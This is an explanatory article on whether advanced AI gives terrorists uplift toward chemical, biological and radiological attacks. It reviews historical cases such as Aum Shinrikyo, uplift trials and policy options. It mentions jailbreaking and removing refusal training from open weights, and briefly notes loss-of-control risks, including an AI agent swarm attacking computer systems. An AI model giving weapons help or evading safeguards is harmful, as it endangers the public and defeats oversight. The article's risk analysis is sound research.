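# Terrorist access to advanced AI, and whether restricting AI development would reduce the threat

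## The argument and its terms

The security policy debate over terrorist access to advanced AI is about whether AI could help terrorist groups and lone attackers kill many people, and what governments and AI companies should do about it. The debate is mostly about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which users can ask about almost anything, from a tax form to a failed laboratory procedure. The groups and attackers are non-state actors, meaning they act without a government's authority. Most of the concern is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and above all biological ones, because a contagious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. AI might also help with conventional attacks, which use explosives, firearms, vehicles or drones.

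Some of those who warn of the threat draw a conclusion from it about AI development as a whole. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some people want to kill on a large scale.
2. Most of them lack the skill to do it.
3. AI can supply that skill.
4. Stronger AI models will supply more of it.
5. Therefore governments should slow or halt the development of stronger models.

Few people put it this baldly, and some who accept the four claims about the threat do not accept the conclusion.

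### Two populations that hardly overlap

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a careful version of the first three claims. It starts from the idea that a person with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without especially scarce materials, though Karnofsky acknowledges that experts dispute this for biological weapons. Such a person could perhaps also coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. Few people have the training, and even fewer also want to use it for mass killing. But if an AI model could advise novices as well as such an expert, everyone with access to the model would have that help, including people who want to kill.

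A rough calculation shows why the argument has force. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that roughly 30,000 people, or one in 270,000 worldwide, could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. Others might put the number lower, and assembling a virus is only part of making a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use such a weapon, and that trained biologists are as likely as anyone else to do so. Among the world's eight billion people, about 8,000 would then have the will, but the expected number with both the will and the skill would be 0.03. An AI that gave everyone perfect advice would move the number of capable attackers from 0.03 towards 8,000. The ratio between those figures is about 270,000 whatever rate one assumes. The 8,000 is a ceiling, though, because these people would still need materials, money, patience and luck.

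Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suspects in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that skill and motive are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a great deal to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill rarely has the discipline to learn how. If he is right, fewer people now have both the skill and the motive than chance would predict, and AI would remove more protection than the arithmetic above suggests.

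Few trained biologists have carried out biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. This fits Karnofsky's picture, but it is weak evidence about people without that training, particularly if long scientific study screens out violent people. A more damaging objection is that people who want to kill may not want biological weapons. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, bioweapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and a bomb or a gun works better for almost any practical purpose. On that view, lack of skill is not the main thing holding attackers back, and an expert adviser would change less than the arithmetic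 implies.

Terrorists who experimented with weapons of mass destruction in the two decades after 2003 produced only relatively crude ones, according to a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of a terrorism research centre at West Point. Either a lack of skill or a lack of interest could explain this, so the history alone does not settle the matter. Amodei says the best objection to his own view is the gap between what a model makes possible and what bad actors will do with it, since months of patient work may be beyond most disturbed individuals. He answers that some ideologically driven terrorists are patient, citing the 9/11 hijackers, and that a rare motive has to appear only once. This is a reasonable argument for precautions, but it does not show how large the risk is or which precautions to take.

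The two-populations argument also leaves out attackers who already have skill. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on an expert discussion, distinguishes chatbots, which can increase the number of people able to attempt harm, from specialised biological design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. Karnofsky's case concerns only the increase in the number of people able to attempt harm.

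### Models, weights and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Developers train a model through a long computation that adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many companies keep them on their own servers and give users access through accounts. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generating models for download on May 26, 2026. The count includes weak models as well as strong ones.

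Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters that block dangerous answers, and ban accounts. Users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, which is called jailbreaking. They don't need to do this with open weights because, as Karnofsky explains, anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. How much safeguards matter depends on what the model could do without them, and the companies themselves have not been sure of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That is a weaker result than finding that the models would provide such help, but public debate often confuses the two.

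Such tests try to measure uplift, which is what a person can do with an AI model beyond what the same person could do with the internet and other tools. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives dangerous information but little uplift, because the textbook was already available. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, two groups of capable non-experts get the same equipment, money, search engines and books, one group also gets the AI model, and researchers compare how many in each group manage to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can safely run this experiment, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty or simply ask the model questions. Karnofsky also suggests that alarm should start with a model that gives a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of success.

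Much of the dispute over uplift is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly. CSIS counts it among the major obstacles terrorists would still face. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security.

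A "mass-casualty attack" is one meant to kill or injure many people, but writers use very different thresholds. Amodei has millions of casualties in mind. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses dollar thresholds, and looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion of damage or a smaller but real likelihood of doing more than $100 billion. A bombing that killed fifty people would probably meet neither standard, so evidence that AI helps with such a bombing is not evidence that it helps with a pandemic.

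### From the threat to the remedy

Even if all four claims about the threat are true, the conclusion could still be wrong. The policy it recommends is justified only if slowing or halting development would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh the drawbacks, and would do so better than the alternatives. Advocates often leave this premise unstated.

That premise can fail in several ways. If a model that can coach a novice is already available for download, halting training would not remove existing copies. If makers of synthetic DNA refused dangerous orders, a well-coached novice might still be unable to get the material. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, accepts that restrictions of this kind could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice, and says that "No AI risk is only about AI". Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Karnofsky's test is that a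 precaution should prevent more expected damage than it causes, counting those postponed benefits, which he calls a high bar. Some developers may also continue their work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the idea that everyone in the industry secretly wants to slow down.

Karnofsky does not in fact conclude that development should slow across the board. He proposes "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model can coach a novice to a catastrophic weapon, the developer must make sure that determined users cannot extract that help and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot do both should neither release nor even store such a model, which would probably mean pausing further development as the warning signs appear. The pause is a fallback, tied to a measured capability. (Karnofsky disclosed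 in 2024 that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

"Restricting AI" can mean two things. A development restriction slows or halts the training of stronger models. An access restriction limits who may use an existing model, or whether its developer may publish the weights. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a development restriction, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Amodei's June 2026 proposal, reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), is closer to an access restriction. It would require frontier models to pass rigorous tests, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and would let the authorities block or reverse the release of any that failed.

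Each part of the argument calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Setting a baseline from past attacks | Claims 1 and 2: how many people try to kill on a large scale, and whether lack of skill is what stops them |
| Measuring AI's help to inexperienced people | Claim 3, under controlled conditions |
| Checking what public chatbots reveal and how terrorists use them | Claim 3, in the world outside the laboratory |
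| Putting a number on the risk | Claims 1 to 4 taken together |
| Comparing government priorities with the evidence | Whether official alarm tracks the support for claims 1 to 4 |
| Tracing how advanced AI reaches terrorists | Claim 4: whether the extra skill in stronger models gets to them |
| Judging a slowdown or halt | The unspoken premise: whether restricting development would reduce the danger, and at what cost |
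| Comparing it with narrower measures | The unspoken premise again: whether something else would work better |

Claim 4 combines two claims. The first is that stronger models can do more, and support for this is growing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving frontier capabilities, in pathogen design for example, are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. The second is that terrorists will get hold of those capabilities. The relevant quantity here is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability without safeguards. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Karnofsky's scenario to show how hard it is to put a number on the risk, because an analyst would have to assign a probability to the release of a weapon that nobody has seen,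 by a method that nobody can specify.

### Misuse and loss of control

Calls to slow AI development often combine the threat of terrorist misuse with a separate threat, loss of control. Misuse occurs when a person who wants to do harm uses an AI model to help them. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct, which can happen without a terrorist. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

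Misuse and loss of control have different causes and may need different remedies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. xAI draws a similar distinction in its safety framework, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It gives the example that better hacking ability raises the danger from a rogue AI but has little effect on the risk of a bioterrorist attack.

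The distinction matters for reading the calls for a slowdown that company leaders made in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists bioterrorism among AI's risks, but the two developments he gives as reasons for slowing down both concern control: AI's growing part in building its successors, and a swarm of AI agents that attacked outside computer systems. Citing the essay as support for restricting AI because of terrorists therefore misapplies an argument about control. Conversely, if the terrorism argument fails, the case for slowing AI on grounds of control still has to be judged on its own evidence.

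The two risks share some remedies. Strong security keeps a model's weights from terrorists, and Karnofsky expects it to be useful against many other threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Extra time could also help with both risks if developers spend some of it on safeguards against misuse. But research on whether models obey their makers does little to protect against a user who gives harmful orders.

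### The main positions

People who take the terrorist threat seriously disagree about what to do. Some would restrict development, so that dangerous capabilities arrive later or not at all. Others would restrict access, letting training continue but keeping dangerous capabilities behind safeguards and dangerous weights unpublished. A third group would make weapons harder to build and attacks less deadly, whatever AI can do, through measures such as synthesis screening (checks by makers of synthetic DNA and RNA on their customers and orders), early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. A fourth would keep developing AI to strengthen defences, arguing that it may be among the best tools against those who misuse it.

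Many people hold more than one of these views. Amodei, for example, wants frontier development to go more slowly but thinks stopping or pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable. He also supports mandatory synthesis screening and expects AI to help with defence.

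## Setting a baseline from past attacks

Judging how much AI adds to the terrorist threat requires knowing what terrorists managed without it. Without that baseline, it is easy to blame AI for dangers that already existed, or to assume that attackers lacked only knowledge. Past attacks bear on the argument's first two claims, about motive and skill. They also show what else got in the attackers' way, which matters because AI adds to the danger only if it lowers a barrier that was holding someone back.

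### What the attackers achieved

The table lists the best-known chemical and biological cases since 1990 alongside two conventional attacks. It follows a September 2026 article in CTC Sentinel by Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the think tank New America.

| Case | Resources | Aim | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult: nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, 1995 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, recruited scientists | Mass killing, to hasten an apocalypse | 13 |
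| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One government weapons scientist with access to secure laboratories | Unclear; the letters went to journalists and members of Congress | 5 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq: chlorine bombs, 2006–07 | An insurgent network with access to industrial chlorine | Mass poisoning | The blasts killed people, but the chlorine apparently did not |
| Islamic State: mustard agent, 2015–17 | About 30,000 fighters and a large population to tax | A battlefield weapon | No figure in Bergen's account |
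| Ricin plots in Britain (2003), Germany (2018) and India (2025) | Individuals and small cells | Poisoning | 0 |
| Orlando nightclub shooting, 2016 | One man with semi-automatic weapons | Mass killing | 49 |
| New Orleans truck attack, 2025 | One man with a truck | Mass killing | 14 |

Attackers with more resources did not necessarily kill more people. In Orlando, one man with no training from a terrorist group killed nearly four times as many people as Aum killed in the subway. Islamic State at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but the mustard agent it made was weaker than the mustard agent armies used in the First World War.

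The anthrax letters differ from the other cases because the attacker already had the necessary skills. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading researcher on biological weapons, sent them alone. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, this was the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. Ivins fits Karnofsky's description of the rare person with both the training and the will. But the five deaths are a poor guide to how many people such a person could kill, because Ivins mailed the letters to particular people, and someone trying to kill thousands would have used a different method.

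Most other biological incidents killed nobody. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters caused deaths. Some attackers did not intend to kill. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh religious movement infected 751 people in Oregon with Salmonella, 45 of whom went to hospital. The group meant only to make people ill for a short time.

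### What held the attackers back

Aum is the best case for answering this, because researchers could ask the people involved. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, in a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, used the project's findings to examine why the cult's biological weapons failed. The barriers identified in this and other cases are materials, tacit knowledge, organisation, detection and motive.

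Aum's first obstacle was probably getting the materials. It worked mainly on anthrax and on botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, and Bleek thinks it most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. The cult made such strains harder to get by avoiding legitimate suppliers, presumably because police could have traced the purchase. An AI adviser can tell a group which materials it needs but cannot supply them. Mail-order DNA might offer another way to obtain some viruses, but Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, point out that buying fragments is only the first step of a complicated process. In a 2002 experiment that rebuilt poliovirus from such fragments, one of the hardest steps depended on a craft skill that the published instructions did not convey.

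Aum had scientists but lacked tacit knowledge. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to grow. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge, and AI would probably not affect them equally. Some of it is "weak", meaning that experts could write it down but haven't. A model trained on enough laboratory conversation might supply much of this. Some is bodily skill. Amateur biologists in Manchester, for example, reported that it took weeks to learn to use a pipette properly. A chatbot can coach someone through that, but the person still has to practise. The rest is collective and develops when specialists from different fields work together. AI might stand in for some of the missing specialists, though researchers could hardly have tested this in 2014, when Jefferson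 and colleagues were writing.

Chemical weapons were less demanding in this way. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical agent can "follow the recipe". Aum's results support this. Besides the subway attack, it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and killed eight people, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. If written advice is the main thing a chatbot adds, it should help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. But chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the worst case is much smaller than the pandemic that worries Amodei.

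Aum was also badly run. Its leaders pursued earthquake machines and plasma guns alongside real weapons, and quickly lost interest. When they tested their supposed botulinum toxin on mice, the mice stayed healthy. A member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. The cult still sprayed the liquid near the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed the attacks.

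Bleek attributes the failure as much to this bungling as to the difficulty of the weapons themselves, and warns that later groups may be less inept. The balance between the two causes matters a lot for AI, because an AI that gave expert advice could catch some of the technical mistakes Aum made. It is much less clear that advice would have helped leaders who ignored the results of their own tests on mice.

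Removing one barrier might not have changed the result. Bleek argues that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would then have dispersed it so crudely that few outsiders fell ill. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires four independent steps and the attacker has a one-in-five chance of completing each. The chance of success is 1 in 625. A tool that guarantees success at one step raises it to 1 in 125, whereas a tool that raises the odds at every step to one in two raises it to 1 in 16. So a model that helps moderately with every step could be more dangerous than one that helps greatly with only one, and testing a single step could miss this.

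Police slowed Aum down once, more or less by accident. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, but it later had several years to try again. AI could help attackers avoid detection by letting them consult a machine instead of a human expert who might report them. It could also expose them, since a company can keep records of what its users ask.

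AI advice affects motive less directly than it affects the other barriers. Jefferson and colleagues list the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among five "myths", meaning misleading assumptions rather than outright falsehoods. Aum did want such weapons, and al-Qaeda spent significant resources looking for chemical and biological ones. But failure can weaken that desire. According to Bleek, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If AI made success look likely, a group that had given up on these weapons might reconsider.

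### Few cases and hidden failures

All this rests on very few cases. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax, Aum's and the 2001 letters, and cautions against generalising from a group as strange as Aum. Rosenau (2001), however, argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that if such a rich and determined group failed, mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people have alleged. That inference is fair for groups like Aum but weaker for a competent group or a trained insider. The long absence of a catastrophe is also less reassuring than it sounds, since even fifty years without one would be statistically compatible with a yearly chance of nearly 6 percent.

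Attempts can also fail without anyone knowing they took place. In the summer of 1993, residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained of a foul smell coming from Aum's headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 118 complaints on July 1 alone. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no apparent health risk beyond the nuisance. The cult was spraying a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria from the roof. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. According to *Anthrax revisited*, investigators have uncovered only a small fragment of the cult's programme.

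Counting hidden failures makes past attackers look less capable, because it lowers the share of attempts that succeeded. But it also means that more people have tried than the record shows. If AI improves the odds of each attempt, the number of people trying may matter more than the low success rate. Failure does not always deter attackers. Aum kept trying after its biological weapons failed, and later killed people with sarin.

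Published totals can also mislead, because they depend on what the compilers count. *From pandemics to preparedness* lists 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020. The second dataset also lists 18 "nuclear" events. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so it presumably includes plots and other activity short of an attack.

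The starting year also matters. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds that chemical incidents rose to 32 in 2016 and then fell to three to five a year by 2020–21, before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who uses 2021 as the baseline could mistake an ordinary return to earlier levels for an effect of AI.

### Whether precedent still holds

In a May 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argue that terrorists are inventive but mostly adapt things that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. Terrorists seldom work at the frontiers of knowledge, and the three expect this pattern to continue. They start from the idea that a tool matters for what people can do with it, whatever its makers intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer,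 sold to remind motorists about their parking, also worked in bombs.

To judge AI by this standard, Glazzard and colleagues ask what it can do for terrorists, how easily they can use it and what effect it has. They condensed these questions from two earlier lists of what attracts violent groups to a technology, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested either list empirically. Chatbots are easy to get and speed up propaganda and research on targets. But the researchers see little evidence of a workable route from a chatbot's answer to a new kind of weapon, and think that chemical, biological and radiological weapons still demand a great deal of skill. They cite cyberterrorism as a precedent. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack through computers, but there has still been no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation,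 and terrorists in those years turned to knives and vehicles.

Bergen accepts most of this history and thinks American officials exaggerated the danger before the 2003 Iraq war, but he doubts the pattern will last. He thinks high barriers kept terrorists from true weapons of mass destruction, and that AI combined with synthetic biology may lower those barriers. He points to Stanford scientists' announcement in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which attack bacteria, not people. He also cites a 2022 exercise in which a drug-discovery model proposed thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Terrorists are often educated enough to use such tools. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied five major jihadist attacks and found that every mastermind had a university degree.

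These examples are weaker than they look. Both demonstrations concern design, and Aum did not fail because it lacked a novel design. Bergen himself says that making new viruses still requires special laboratories, and he repeats the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's warning that a list of chemicals does not show that anyone could make them or that they would work. The evidence on education can support either side. If terrorist groups have had graduates and engineers for decades and have still mostly used bombs, guns and vehicles, a lack of general education was not what limited them.

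Bergen is more persuasive about the limits of precedent. He quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and observes that the United States learned on 9/11 how disastrous this mistake can be. An official who had used earlier hijackings to predict the attacks would have been badly wrong.

Still, the two articles disagree more about AI than about terrorists. By the standard Glazzard and colleagues apply, that terrorists choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, biological weapons would attract terrorists if AI gave them those qualities. Past attacks are good evidence of how terrorists choose weapons, but they cannot show whether AI has changed those choices, because almost everyone in the record worked without it.

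## Measuring how much AI helps an inexperienced attacker

Controlled trials test the argument's third claim, that AI can supply skills an attacker lacks, by comparing people who work with AI to similar people who work without it. Historical cases don't allow this comparison. Researchers have run about ten such trials since 2023. On written tasks, AI has sometimes helped novices a great deal. In laboratory work, the main results show no clear benefit, but those trials used models that are now more than a year old.

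### How an uplift trial works

Real trials follow the outline of Karnofsky's ideal experiment but use a safe task that requires skills like those an attacker would need. Researchers randomly assign novices to a control group with only internet access or to a group that also has one or more AI models, then compare how many in each group succeed.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more able to begin with. The control group matters just as much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of getting them. But nobody measured what similar students could have found with a search engine, so the exercise provides little evidence about uplift.

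Careful researchers also publish their main measure of success in advance, so they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards. They hide from graders which group produced each piece of work.

The usual weakness of these trials is a small sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of novices can complete a task using only the internet and that AI doubles this to 10 percent. A trial with 80 people in each group would then typically produce four successes without AI and eight with it. But if AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least eight of the twelve successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this figure is below 5 percent, so they would report no significant effect even though AI had doubled the success rate.

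A trial of this size would detect the doubling at most one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group. If the task were easier and AI raised success from 30 percent to 60 percent, 80 people in each group would almost always be enough to detect the increase.

A trial can find no significant effect even when AI does help, so it is more useful to ask how large an effect the trial could have ruled out.

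### Early and small trials

The first controlled studies found that AI helped little. In a 2024 study, RAND, an American think tank, had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some with an AI model and the rest with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, and RAND concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of the 100 participants in its own 2024 study, half of them experts and half students. It found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

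Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it tested how much Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the paper lists no test of whether chance could explain the gap. The result still helped persuade Anthropic to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. In a separate laboratory trial with eight people that year, Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small could have detected only a very large effect.

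In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported another small laboratory trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but the individual results it describes add up to two.

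Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have made both groups' results look better. The trial is more useful for the team's observations. An earlier version of the experiment used a ChatGPT model with voice and vision, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The final version used a text-based model and largely avoided this problem, but some users complained that they had to search long answers for the next step.

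Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since otherwise a trial can't detect a benefit from AI. The next trial showed the danger of choosing a task that is too hard.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, without using a dangerous one. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to pick the right materials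 from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the extra safety filters that companies add for the public, so the filters did not limit the help the models could give.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The uncertainty is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter of the control group's or multiplied it by 2.6.

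Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had also expected too many, predicting 12 and 27 percent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, says the result surprised many experts. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is the same problem as in the invented example.

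The other measures mostly lean towards a modest benefit:

- **Growing cells.** 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55 percent without it, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was 80 to 63 percent, which was significant. That second comparison leaves out the people who dropped out, though, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.
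- **Partial progress.** Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- **All tasks combined.** A statistical model that pooled the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

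The partial progress matters because an attacker could keep going after eight weeks. But the trial was also easier than an attack, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process. Karnofsky's threshold for alarm was a better than 10 percent chance of success within six months. In this trial, about 5 percent of people with AI completed part of the process, in less time but under much easier conditions. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 were probably below his threshold for people like the participants.

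### Trials of written and computer-based work

A study published the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. The team came mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies training data. The problems came from eight sets of test questions, and some took up to 13 hours.

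The main result is that people with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. This figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.4 times. The trial was not fully randomised, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with AI and without it. Even with these two caveats, the effect was large.

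One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own fields. Models working alone often do better still. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the test's original study scored 44 percent, and Zhang and colleagues note that it beat 94 percent of the virologists. In another SecureBio evaluation, a newer model that had not yet been released outperformed every expert in the comparison.

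The virologists' low scores reflect the test's design more than their expertise. Test-takers get a question right only if they pick out every true statement in a list, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The test shows that models can give expert advice on laboratory problems, but not that a novice would know which problem to ask about.

AI did not help on one set of problems, a long exercise in virus design, where the people without it did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, a good part of AI's advantage on written tasks comes from finding the right information. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

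Nearly 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran the largest trial of attack planning, with 527 participants. Most had a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no degree in the field. Each person played an attacker described in a one-page profile. The chemical, biological and radiological plans had to aim for at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear exercise was about smuggling material. Some people planned with an AI model and some with only a search engine. A third group planned first without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

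The model gave a clear benefit only for radiological plans. Biological plans raised the least concern. For chemical plans, the model helped people improve the practical side of an existing plan but not its science. These results do not fit well with the expectation that written advice should help most with chemical weapons. Amazon then added safeguards against radiological misuse, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers tested it again.

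To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and fairly large, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. This guards against false alarms, but AI could still have provided a smaller benefit where the finding was "no material uplift." The experts also judged the plans only on paper, because nobody could try them out.

### Why written tasks and laboratory work give different answers

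Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. A ratio of odds on exam questions measures something different from a ratio of people who completed a laboratory procedure. But the gap between the results is too large for the difference in units alone to explain.

Part of the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness to novices comes from who writes the questions. Experts write test questions in precise technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice in a laboratory may see only that the cells look wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to ask a good question or notice a bad answer. In their trial, 40 percent of participants with AI access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

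Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer loses only one mark. A wrong choice of material can ruin a week's work without any sign of what went wrong, so a person who gets most things right may score well on the test and still never complete the procedure.

Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because some things are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

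### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These findings seem to support the view that tacit knowledge protects the public, but Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argue that it protects much less than people assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. They use these cases to identify what makes such projects succeed, and argue that language models can put it into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about how to recover live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon.

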